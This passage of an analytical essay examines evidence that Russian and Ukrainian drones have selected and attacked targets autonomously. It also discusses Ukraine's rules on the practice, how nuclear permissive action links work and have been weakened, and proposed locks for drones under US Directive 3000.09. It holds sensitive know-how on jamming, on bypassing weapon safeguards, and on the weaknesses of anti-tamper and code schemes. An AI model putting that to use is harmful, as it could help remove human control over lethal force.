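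CSIS's July 2026 judgement that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy seems to contradict this view, but Bondar and Mande use a demanding standard. Given a goal, the weapon must plan its own route, navigate without satellites, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike. A drone can fall well short of that and still choose what it attacks. Their judgement is therefore good evidence that a dependable, self-sufficient drone does not yet exist, but weaker evidence that a person still chooses every target.

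The weapon they say comes closest is Russia's V2U, a fixed-wing attack drone in combat use since February 2025. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from Ukrainian specialists who have taken apart captured examples. It has a single satellite navigation receiver and probably finds its way mainly by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the ground, according to *Угроза будущего* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian outlet Telegraf. Early examples also had a mobile-phone connection that let an operator fly them. In September 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, reported examining a third V2U without one. It had no communication link at all for jamming to interrupt. He wrote that such a drone could patrol above a road or railway looking for targets, and that some had already attacked crowds at a market.

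The drone had no radio, so nobody was controlling it in flight. But its software did not necessarily choose the target, because a person could have loaded a fixed one before launch, as with many cruise missiles. Beskrestnov's reports of attacks on a market are also hard to interpret, because the drone may have picked out the crowd, mistaken it for something else or flown to a programmed spot.

There is more direct evidence about another Russian drone, the cheap, mass-produced Molniya. On 6 July 2026 one killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Tom's Hardware. It was one of about six drones, none of which sent out radio signals. Operators had directed it to a petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact object to hit, such as a propane tank. The computers recovered from the attack and from earlier test flights were unencrypted,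 so investigators could read which classes of object the drones were trained to attack. Meduza (2026) notes that the newspaper's report does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people, although its reporters photographed two others.

Before reaching a propane tank, the drone failed to clear a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. They died because of faulty flying, which better target recognition would not have prevented. Bondar nevertheless told the newspaper that it was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. McAuliffe describes the same drone as partly autonomous, because people had picked the general area. Both descriptions are defensible, depending on what counts as the target. If it was the station, the software only chose where to hit it, which is close to ordinary terminal guidance,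 but if it was whichever tank the software found there, the software selected the target.

Russia has made similar claims. In August 2026 a Russian deputy defence minister said that the army was making more use of FPV drones that find and strike targets by themselves, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026). Russia has an interest in boasting and Ukraine in raising the alarm, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would usually be. The recovered code, however, does not depend on either side's word about its intentions. Ukraine has also gone beyond terminal guidance. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that it had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea in recent months, after a smaller experiment without an operator link in 2024.

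Beskrestnov, who also advises Ukraine's defence ministry, judged in June 2026 that both sides were in early combat testing of software that picks a target and decides to attack, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*. Moving from terminal guidance to choosing a target is mainly a software change, and both armies have made it in some form. Making the choice reliable takes much more work, and neither army has achieved it.

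### How many mistakes are too many

An army can use automatic targeting before the software is reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that drones with this software search an area containing 1,000 possible targets, of which 10 are valid. The software detects 90 per cent of valid targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else, so the drones attack 9 valid targets and about 20 other objects. The software classifies about 98 per cent of the objects correctly, but about two in three attacks are mistakes.

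Even perfect detection of valid targets would add only one correct attack and leave the 20 mistaken ones. To make half the attacks correct, the developers would have to cut false alarms from 2 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. Using the drone where a larger share of objects are valid targets could help more than either change. If 100 of the 1,000 objects were valid, the same software would attack 90 of them and only 18 others. Claims about a drone's accuracy therefore mean little unless we know where an army plans to use it.

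A commander who counted only the drones used would prefer the software. In the first case, 29 drones attack 9 valid targets, or about 3.2 drones for each. If three-quarters of the drones reach what they aim at, in line with CSIS's figures for terminal guidance, the army uses about 4.3 drones per valid hit. If hand-flown drones succeed 10 to 20 per cent of the time, the army would need 5 to 10 of them per hit, even if the pilots never picked the wrong target. The case against the software depends on whether the other 20 objects are decoys and burnt-out wrecks or ambulances, family cars and the army's own lorries.

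Poor reliability is thus a barrier only as long as commanders refuse to accept that error rate. They have some reason to refuse, because errors could harm their own side. Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, are wary of autonomous weapons, especially if false alarms could lead to friendly fire. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might go wrong on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary for some time, at least to guide the drone to the right area before it begins to search.

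That self-interest weakens as the target gets further from the army's own troops. Far behind enemy lines, a mistake may kill civilians but is unlikely to kill the commander's own soldiers. A radio link is also hardest to maintain there. If jamming stops hand-flown drones from getting through, the commander has to choose between accepting the software's mistakes and not attacking at all, and the same error rate can then look acceptable.

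## The 2024 Ukrainian test of drones with no operator link

Ukrainian forces may have made that choice as early as 2024, when they reportedly launched ten drones that nobody could watch or call back. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, described the launch to New Scientist at a press event organised by a Ukrainian embassy. The magazine published the story on 10 June 2026 as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, one of whose professors commented on it.

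### What the drones did, and what pilots found later

The ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes to a stretch of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, according to the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom's article *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. They then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which software searched the area and attacked whatever it recognised. The crew received no video and could not intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

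If this is accurate, the drones are autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition, because software chose the targets and people chose only the area, the time and the mode.

The account relies on Kokhanovskyy's word. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal points out that nobody has published footage or other direct evidence. The date is also uncertain. Glavcom places the test about two years before the interview, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking Chasiv Yar. A memory error could explain the discrepancy, but the discrepancy still makes the test harder to check against other records.

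Kokhanovskyy also has a reason to say that autonomous weapons have already worked in combat. He now develops systems that intercept Russia's Shahed attack drones, and when journalists asked whether he wanted them to work fully autonomously, he said he would like that very much. But if he were inventing a success, he would probably claim more than one lorry, and he was speaking at an event held by his own government, which says it forbids what he described. The technology is also plausible, given what both armies have done since. The launch probably happened, but the evidence about the deaths is weaker.

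The later flight shows at most that dead soldiers and a wrecked lorry were in the area after the drones had gone in. Artillery, mines and piloted drones were constantly killing people on that front, so the bodies may have been there already. Pictures of the same ground from just before the launch would largely settle this, but neither Glavcom nor Tom's Hardware mentions any.

Even if the drones killed the soldiers, nobody knows whether the software targeted the men or the lorry they were standing beside. Nobody saw whether the soldiers were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender. As late as 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets independently. If that was also true of these drones, "everything it sees" may be almost literally true, and the victims were likely to be Russian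 soldiers only because of where the drones were sent.

Some retellings are more definite than the evidence supports. *Line Crossed?* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, changes "a couple of soldiers" to "two Russian soldiers", though it adds "if true". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), calls the deaths the first confirmed case of AI systems killing people in combat, although neither it nor the article cites a second witness.

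Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, may be a second source for the 2024 killings, besides Kokhanovskyy. A Tom's Hardware article on the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia mentions the 2024 killings in the same sentence as Fedorov's remarks about Ukraine's later tests in Crimea. If Fedorov confirmed the deaths himself, the evidence is much stronger, but the outlet may just have been repeating Kokhanovskyy's story. The government has not confirmed the test, and Gerald Mako, who studies military AI at Cambridge, thinks it is unlikely to (*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

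### What Ukraine's rule says

According to Glavcom, Kokhanovskyy said nobody had used the drones on a large scale because the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. Speakers at the event said the government lets AI help with the earlier steps but requires a person to take part in identifying and confirming the target.

It is unclear which targets the rule covers. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans, but 24 Kanal reports that a person must also confirm attacks by Kokhanovskyy's interceptors, whose targets are uncrewed. Another interceptor, tested in the Kharkiv region, is consistent with a rule that covers uncrewed targets. It automates 95 per cent of the process, but the operator still selects the target and orders the attack, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region*.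 Yet The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes a third Ukrainian interceptor, Octopus, as designed to work without human approval for each interception. Either the ministry makes exceptions for air defence or one of these accounts is wrong.

None of these reports cites a written order, a date or a penalty. In 2025 CSIS found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy, which would make a ban hard to apply consistently. An interviewee told GZERO Media, an American outlet, that Ukraine wanted to comply with international law on autonomous weapons, but that no such law existed and Ukraine would not stop anyone from developing them in the meantime. The rule therefore looks more like a ministry position than a statute. The ministry could presumably change it without parliament's approval, and perhaps without telling the public.

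Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, gives more detailed guidance in *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet for Ukraine's forces. It lists the booklet as training material, so the guidance does not have the force of an order. Geneva Call acknowledges that Ukraine's armed forces lack clear regulations on unmanned systems. It calls for human control over both the choice of target and the moment of attack, and recommends autonomous systems only where the user knows how many civilians are present and someone can watch and intervene. It also says that a drone that loses its link should return, shut down or neutralise itself, whereas the drones in Terminator mode were meant to attack without a link.

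The booklet's checklist also contains an exemption. A crew must confirm every item before launch unless a superior commander authorises the launch. One item is that the operator keeps the final decision to attack, so the exemption, read literally, lets one officer waive that requirement. The drafters may have meant only to let a commander excuse minor omissions, but the text does not separate those from the rule on human control.

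It is therefore uncertain whether the 2024 test broke any rule. The ban may have come later, or a commander or the ministry may have allowed an exception for an experiment. Glavcom and Tom's Hardware do not say who ran the test or who approved it. Whether or not the test was allowed, the drones had no technical barrier to prevent it, because the crew only had to use a mode that the software already offered.

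### Talks on relaxing the rule

According to Glavcom, Kokhanovskyy said the authorities were discussing a looser rule with defence companies. Tom's Hardware attributes the same claim to officials at the event, which would make the claim more reliable.

Other senior Ukrainians had been arguing in that direction for months. In April 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, head of the President's Office, said that both armies had reached "a certain maximum" with existing control technologies and that Ukraine needed autonomous systems able to identify targets independently (Mazurenko, 2026, *Head of Zelenskyy's Office reveals Ukraine is preparing technological presents for Russians*). His words are compatible with the existing rule, because a system can identify a target without deciding to attack it. Fedorov, while still minister, went further in a New York Times profile republished by the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg,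 calling autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and saying only they could guarantee security. The profile also describes resistance within the army, where some commanders thought his plans for robotic warfare ignored conditions in the trenches.

President Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July, so Fedorov's later statements are not government policy. In September Fedorov announced a private venture, the "Army of Robots", to replace people on the battlefield (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*). Danylo Tsvok, who leads the defence ministry's work on AI, was more cautious in AP's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI*: "It's not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield".

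The tests against fuel stores and equipment in Crimea, which Fedorov disclosed after leaving office, suggest that either the rule covers only attacks on people or somebody made an exception to it. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported any deaths from the tests. A rule with that limit would protect people only if the software never mistook a person for equipment and nobody was standing near the fuel.

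In September the ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year and that a human makes the decision to use the technology, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. This wording is a weaker version of the old rule, because the crew in 2024 also decided to use the technology but had no say in what it attacked. The ministry may only have been describing terminal guidance, since its tests that month required drones to detect and lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away.

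As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced looser targeting rules, but it has made it easier to bring new drones into service. In November the cabinet let the ministry approve a drone within ten working days based on the manufacturer's documents, without the General Staff first confirming a need for it, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukraine has simplified the regulations governing drones, electronic warfare equipment, and explosives*. The ministry must still verify specifications and test results. The published summary does not mention who chooses targets, but faster approval leaves officials less time to find out what a new drone's software can do.

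Ukraine has also told the United Nations, in a submission on military AI, that the main risks include an arms race leading to "fully autonomous weapon systems operating without human intervention" and the hasty use of weapons that identify targets badly. This warning gives the government a diplomatic reason to keep the rule and a reason to say little about exceptions.

### The earlier report from Libya

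In 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya made a claim similar to Kokhanovskyy's. It reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used the Turkish Kargu-2 and other weapons against retreating fighters in 2020. It described autonomous weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

The panel described how the weapons could work but did not establish that any particular Kargu-2 operated that way, that its software chose the target, or that anyone died as a result. Glavcom notes that nobody confirmed a death. One News Page's early 2023 feature *Drone advances in Ukraine could bring dawn of killer robots* still found no confirmed case of a country using robots that had killed entirely on their own.

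The evidence from Ukraine is more specific than the Libyan claim, because someone in the industry has described one mission there, including the place, the number of drones, the name of the mode they used and the result. But no independent investigator has examined that account, whereas the Libyan claim came from investigators with no commercial interest in drones.

### Why outsiders can seldom tell

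To someone on the ground, a drone that chose a lorry by itself looks the same as one whose pilot marked the lorry from half a kilometre away, because software flies the last stretch in both cases.

Radio silence is only a clue, since drones on fibre-optic cables and drones with a preloaded target are silent too. Investigators can use software recovered from a wreck to learn what the drone could recognise and attack. If the drone had several modes, they also need to know which one was active on that flight. The explosion may have destroyed the computer that recorded it.

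Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were unusually lucky to recover readable code. Some of the Russian drones had failed to explode, and Ukraine held the ground where they fell and wanted to publicise the attack. In the 2024 test, any wreckage fell in an area that Ukrainian forces were attacking, so probably only Russian troops could have collected it. They may have had no reason to think these quadcopters were unusual.

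The best evidence would be with the unit that launched the drones. Mako points out that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks harder to prove and easier to deny. The Geneva Call booklet asks crews to store the video, telemetry and control commands from every mission, but they have little to store if the drone transmits nothing. Before launch, they could still record the mode, the search area and the name of the officer who approved them. This record would show whether a person had chosen the target, but only if the unit kept it honestly and let someone else see it.

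### Why it reportedly happened only once

Kokhanovskyy attributes this to the ministry's ban. If he is right, a rule with no technical enforcement held for two years in a desperate war, which is some of the best evidence in favour of such rules. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose Ukrainian drone regiment took no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control.

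The result may have mattered as much as the rule, because it gave commanders little reason to give up manual piloting. The success rate was 30 per cent if three of the ten drones each hit a separate target, or 10 per cent if one drone hit the lorry and killed the soldiers next to it. By CSIS's figures, pilots flying by hand already achieve rates in that range. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, told New Scientist that human control remains more effective at this stage of the war, as well as more ethical. Without video, the unit also could not learn what the other drones had done, and the developers got no footage for improving the software.

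Fear of hitting their own side probably discouraged commanders too. The interviewee who spoke to GZERO Media described cases in which recognition software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, because a person still made the final decision and could correct the error, which would have been impossible in Terminator mode. These cases persuaded those involved to keep a person in charge of that decision.

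If the ban was what stopped such flights, Ukraine could resume them as soon as the ministry relaxed it. If the reason was poor results, better software would bring the flights back and increase pressure on the ministry to permit them. The claim that the test was a one-off also comes from Kokhanovskyy, who might not know what other units had tried. One such mission took two years to become public, so the lack of other reports is only weak evidence that there were no others.

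## Locks on nuclear weapons, and whether drones could have the same

The crew in the 2024 test could set their drones to attack on their own because nothing in the drones prevented it. Many American nuclear weapons, by contrast, have a coded lock that can stop their own crews, called a permissive action link (PAL). The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes it as preventing arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. A Ukrainian crew knows the PIN for its VGI-9 drone, but the soldiers who look after a nuclear weapon normally do not have its code, so they could not use the weapon even if they all agreed to.

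### Why the United States fitted the locks

By the early 1960s the United States had placed nuclear weapons across Europe, some for allied forces to use in a war. President Kennedy worried about their security and stopped sending more until there were plans to fit locks, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. One fear was of "an Ally Seizing a Weapon". In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*).

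Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do, in order of increasing technical difficulty: stop a deranged individual, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, stop American or allied troops from firing without authority in a crisis or in combat, and make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force. Wiesner thought the available equipment would protect well against individuals and deter troops. He did not think it could fully protect a seized weapon, since that would require the weapon to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

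Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has studied the locks from public sources, thinks they were meant to deal with allies and capture. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, writes that they had "nothing to do with our own launch officers". That seems too strong, since Wiesner's list includes American forces. But capture does help explain why the generals accepted the locks. They had resented the suggestion that the military could not be trusted, and feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. According to Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, they came round because they could now put nuclear weapons near the front without the Soviets being able to use any they captured.

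The lock has to be part of the weapon's design. Bellovin advises security engineers to find the one path that every use must take, and block it. In a warhead that path is deep inside, so a padlock on the storage room or a code on the launcher protects much less. The weapon must also not contain the code, or a captor could learn it by taking the weapon apart. Newer PALs permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, and some weapons have a separate system that wrecks critical parts if it detects an intruder. Wiesner wanted a lock in the electronics of every future weapon, so that the option would always exist, and proposed simple combination locks as a stopgap for some older ones. He expected the whole programme to take until August 1964 and cost about $23 million, but according to Bellovin some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, and half the PALs were still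 mechanical combination locks in 1981.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says only that the locks "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts, and the department also relies on guards and procedures.

### Where the codes are

A lock can be strong or almost worthless, depending on who has the code. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". So an order could undo the lock's main benefit without anyone touching the weapon. This helped make the case for the locks, because it answered the objection that they would slow the army down.

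Missile and bomber crews today need a code that higher command transmits once the president has authorised an attack, and the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the code for the land-based Minuteman missiles, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*. For many years, though, Minuteman crews may already have had the code they needed.

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and later Princeton researcher, said that until 1977 the missiles' unlock code was eight zeros and all the crews knew it. The military told Congress that such a code had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own documents. According to a 1973 manual, the code switches were set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch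 checklist has no step for changing them. Blair added that thousands of former crew members could confirm that the switches stayed at zero during a launch.

The best evidence in Blair's reply is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a plan to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. So before the change, the crew had the code in the room with them, whatever its digits were. The change was partly meant to save money. The command wanted fewer crews, working more often, so it wanted to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. That meant relaxing the rule that two people must always watch each other, and requiring a real code from outside compensated for the looser rule.

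Bellovin points out, against Blair, that the Minuteman switches were not strictly a PAL, because they controlled the launch system, not the warhead. But he is not surprised by the zeros, since the Pentagon was very worried that a lock or procedure might prevent a launch the president had ordered. Blair's case shows how that worry could reduce a technical safeguard to a procedural one while the equipment stayed in place.

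The Navy did without such a lock for much longer. Mel Lyman, a retired captain writing for the Naval Submarine League, explains that before October 1997 a submarine's crew checked a launch order against a sealed code that two people controlled on board. If it matched, the captain and the executive officer each announced the release of nuclear weapons over separate systems, and the weapons crew had to hear both. The Navy argued for years that a lock was redundant because a launch needed so many people.

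In 1992 a government commission recommended a lock anyway. Since 1997 the captain's launch key has been in a safe that the crew can open only with a combination derived from the launch message. Two groups ashore set the combination, and each knows only half of it. According to Lyman, the commission dismissed the idea of a rogue crew as fallacious. It wanted to reduce the risk of nuclear war after the Cold War, and a second code would also give the captain more confidence that an order was genuine.

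Submarines are the best nuclear example in favor of procedural controls. They carried missiles without locks for more than three decades, and no crew launched one without authority. But the procedure involved a large, carefully screened crew and an order that many people had to hear. An FPV drone strike involves only a handful of people, and a single commander may approve it.

### Giving the authority away in advance

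A lock that keeps the decision with the president is a problem if an attack kills the president or cuts communications. Before the locks existed, Eisenhower prepared for this possibility by authorising some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) contains the instructions. They covered, among other things, a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault, nuclear or not, on American forces abroad, if there was no time or no way to reach the president. Under those conditions, if Warsaw Pact tanks had overrun American forces in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority.

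Eisenhower tried to limit this delegation. He repeatedly tightened the wording, said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and expected only six or seven top commanders to read the document. Their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or a successor. The instructions stayed largely secret for years. The first published reference dates from the early 1980s, and the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* appeared in 1998, almost four decades after Eisenhower approved the instructions.

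The documents suggest that Kennedy and Johnson continued the arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The White House declined to comment in 1998, but other sources told the newspaper that some elements still existed. If Kennedy did continue it, the president who ordered locks against unauthorised use also left some commanders with authority to act without him. The two policies are compatible, because a commander with advance authority is an authorised user. But that commander needs some way to get the code to use the weapon, and then the lock no longer keeps the decision with the president.

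Armies also give drones more freedom before launch because they fear losing contact with them. War on the Rocks argues that nuclear safeguards concentrate on the time before the president authorises an attack, and that the danger of an unauthorised attack grows after a first limited strike, because war requires flexibility that tight control does not allow. Drone units at the front are always in that later stage, because their commanders already have the authority to attack and use it every day.

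### What a drone's code would have to cover

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents anyone from using a warhead without a valid code. A lock that kept a drone semi-autonomous would have the narrower function of preventing the drone from attacking anything a person hasn't selected. A code alone wouldn't ensure this, because the drone could accept a valid code and then select a target itself.

It therefore matters when the code arrives. If the crew enters it before launch, the drone needs no radio link in flight to receive it. But if nobody has seen the target yet, the code can approve only a mission, an area or a type of target. A code sent during the flight can approve one particular lorry, but jamming may block it. With terminal guidance, the lock could accept the pilot's mark as the approval. The lock conflicts with autonomy when the link fails before the pilot has marked a target. Sauer's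 *Stopping Killer Robots* gives the link's vulnerability as one of the main reasons autonomy is attractive, and a lock that needs the link would remove that advantage.

Some proposed codes for drones give people less control over choosing targets than they seem to. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) describes a weapon with coded keys tied to a specific target. The weapon disarms itself if civilians capture it and destroys itself if hostile forces do. An override can cancel a key, after which the weapon must wait for a new one. But the weapon itself continually generates and processes the keys, and other rules let it strike back at an attacker or attack someone whose behaviour it has learned to treat as hostile. Such keys might make attacks more orderly without putting a person in charge of them.

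*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes something closer to the nuclear two-person rule. A commander and a legal officer would each have to issue an "allow" before a certain class of engagement could proceed, through locks with separate administrators. This would make it harder for an impatient officer to act alone. How much protection it gives depends on how wide the class is. If the two officers allow attacks on "armoured vehicles in this valley until dawn", for example, software still chooses which vehicles to attack.

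Limits on time and area raise the same difficulty. Directive 3000.09 already requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area to stop or consult its operator. A time limit is fairly robust because a clock works without a radio. An area limit is less robust because a drone that has lost satellite navigation may be unable to determine its position. Both limits reduce the number of people at risk, but the drones in the 2024 test could have stayed within them and still chosen which people to attack. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes judging human control by time, geography and "discernment". Discernment is much harder to build into a lock than a time or area limit.

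### Resisting changes to the drone

Someone who wanted to remove a lock might try to alter the drone. American policy requires anti-tamper mechanisms on both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, in proportion to the harm that interference could do. Such hardware might erase a drone's software when it detects tampering, so that an enemy could not copy it or turn the drone against its makers. Supporters of such locks should admit the drawback that good anti-tamper hardware would have kept investigators from reading the computers of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia.

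Signed software would help prevent a drone's own users from making unauthorised changes. The developer adds a digital signature to each approved program, and the drone's computer runs only programs with a valid signature, so a crew could not install a version that skipped the operator's choice. But whoever holds the signing key can approve such a version, and if the approved software already includes an autonomous mode, the crew doesn't need to change it.

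Ordinary phones check signatures too, so cost and size are no longer the serious obstacles they were in 1962. Wiesner's programme included no lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon with a crew of three and a range of 2.4 miles, because it was so small and might be deployed so far forward. Policymakers worried about "unauthorized firing" in a crisis, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, and the weapon's deployment in West Germany ended in 1967.

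Drone crews today are about as small and as close to the enemy as the nuclear crews were, but drones are far more numerous. In 2024 Ukraine bought more than 5,000 a day. If each drone needed its own code, headquarters would have to get thousands of codes a day to units under fire, and a lost message would ground a drone. One code for a whole batch would be easier to manage, but a single leak would expose every drone in it. Nuclear weapons also have guards, screened personnel and the two-person rule, none of which an army could afford for a $480 drone it expects to lose within the hour.

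Commercial parts make the problem worse, because an army may be able to order drones without locks, while a nuclear unit cannot order an unlocked warhead. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested that hardware might be a good point of control for autonomous weapons because their manufacture might have a bottleneck, but said it was unclear what such control would look like. Russian drones use consumer-grade computers, so that bottleneck seems unlikely, at least for small drones. A drone also has no obvious equivalent of the path inside a warhead. A lock on the explosive would block every attack, whether a pilot or a program had picked the target.

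### A permission that should return slowly

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes a more flexible safeguard in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He writes that every autonomous weapon has a "permission state", the set of actions its software may take without new human input. He imagines a drone that may attack within limits its commander has approved. Its link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its view, so the software correctly withdraws its permission to attack. If the link then returns for a moment and that is enough to restore full permission, an enemy can influence when the drone is free to shoot by switching a jammer on and off.

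Oktenli's answer is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". A weapon should lose a permission as soon as a necessary condition fails, and regain it only after good evidence has lasted for some time, a separate source has confirmed it, or an operator has stepped in. A thermostat uses the same idea when it turns the heating on at, for example, 19 degrees and off at 21, so that it does not keep switching at 20.

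His rule has four parts. Before fielding a weapon, developers would state what must be true for it to be allowed each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking or attacking. They would set separate conditions for losing and regaining a permission, so that one clean video frame could not restore it after 30 seconds of corrupted ones. A regained permission would apply only to the evidence that justified it, and would lapse if, for example, the target track or the software version changed. Testers would then attack the recovery process, for example with pulses of jamming, and plot the weapon's permissions over time. The waiting period would vary by weapon, since a defence against a mass missile attack needs to recover faster than a drone near civilians.

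Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy could create a sanctuary by jamming continuously. He replies that leaving the drone's permission to attack unchanged "converts uncertainty into permission" without defeating the jamming. A drone barred from attacking could still navigate, follow a target or return. This is a good answer for a commander who fears losing the drone, but a weaker one for a commander who needs to stop a column of tanks. For that case, Oktenli would still allow attacks on some kinds of target if several onboard sensors agreed. That may be reasonable, but under heavy jamming the software would again decide alone whether to attack.

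The proposal covers how an autonomous weapon should behave once a commander has let it attack by itself, and it would not keep a weapon semi-autonomous. It may be more useful here to investigators, who could see what the drone was allowed to do when it attacked if they could recover its stored permission state. However, the armed force would still write the conditions and could loosen them in a crisis.

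### Whom a lock can hold back

Almost all of these measures work best against an enemy, a thief or a disobedient crew. Anti-tamper hardware protects a captured drone, signatures stop a unit from installing its own software, and codes keep a junior officer from acting without headquarters. None of them restrains the headquarters that issues the codes or the ministry that controls the signing key. Nuclear locks have the same limit by design. A PAL was never meant to stop the president, because the Pentagon's principle is that a nuclear weapon must never detonate without the president's authority and must always detonate on its target when the president orders its use.

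A lock can bind a weapon's owner only if somebody else holds the key. The locks on nuclear weapons meant for allied aircraft in Europe could thwart an allied government because Americans held the code. A country exporting drones could similarly keep the key to any autonomous mode. The buyer would then need a foreign government's consent in the middle of a war, which few armies would accept if they could build their own drones. According to Bellovin, the Soviet Union turned down even the lock itself when the United States offered it the technology in 1971, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people".

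An outside keyholder would also need to know that no unlocked drones existed. ICRAC (2018), a working paper from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, points out that inspectors could easily verify a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles, because such vehicles usually have no room for a crew. Two drones that differ only in software look the same from the outside, so an inspector would have to examine their code, which armies guard closely.

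A government could still limit itself somewhat by giving the signing key to an office outside the military chain of command. A commander then could not change the rule overnight, and any request to change it would leave a record, though the government could overrule that office in a crisis. Directive 3000.09 does not require this. Its anti-tamper rule covers interference by "unauthorized parties", which does not include a commander acting on the Pentagon's orders.

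## US Directive 3000.09 and its waiver for urgent military need

Directive 3000.09 is the main rule on whether an American commander may use a weapon's autonomous mode. It is an internal order, so it binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch points out that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The department issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update in June 2026. The 2012 and 2023 versions set standards for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but do not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Both require top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop or use them.

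### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

The directive's central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". A 2018 government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls the word flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Judgment here means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than controlling it by hand.

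The directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people, including some senior officials, believe it does. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the phrase appears nowhere in the text and that the drafters left it out deliberately. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, had earlier called the supposed requirement "a common misconception" in an interview with Freedberg (*Fear & Loathing In AI*, 2019). The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg in 2026 that a human is always in the loop may have been describing current practice, but the directive would not prevent that practice from changing.

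Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile used where communications have failed. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then turns on its seeker, finds a target with image-recognition software and attacks. Nobody can call it back. He counts the commander's decision and the launch as human judgment, and compares the missile to existing radar-guided ones. In a harder case, an uncrewed aircraft has permission to attack enemy bombers during a mission, and he would again hold the commander who sent it responsible. He expects an autonomous tank to need much closer oversight, because the ground is more cluttered than the sky.

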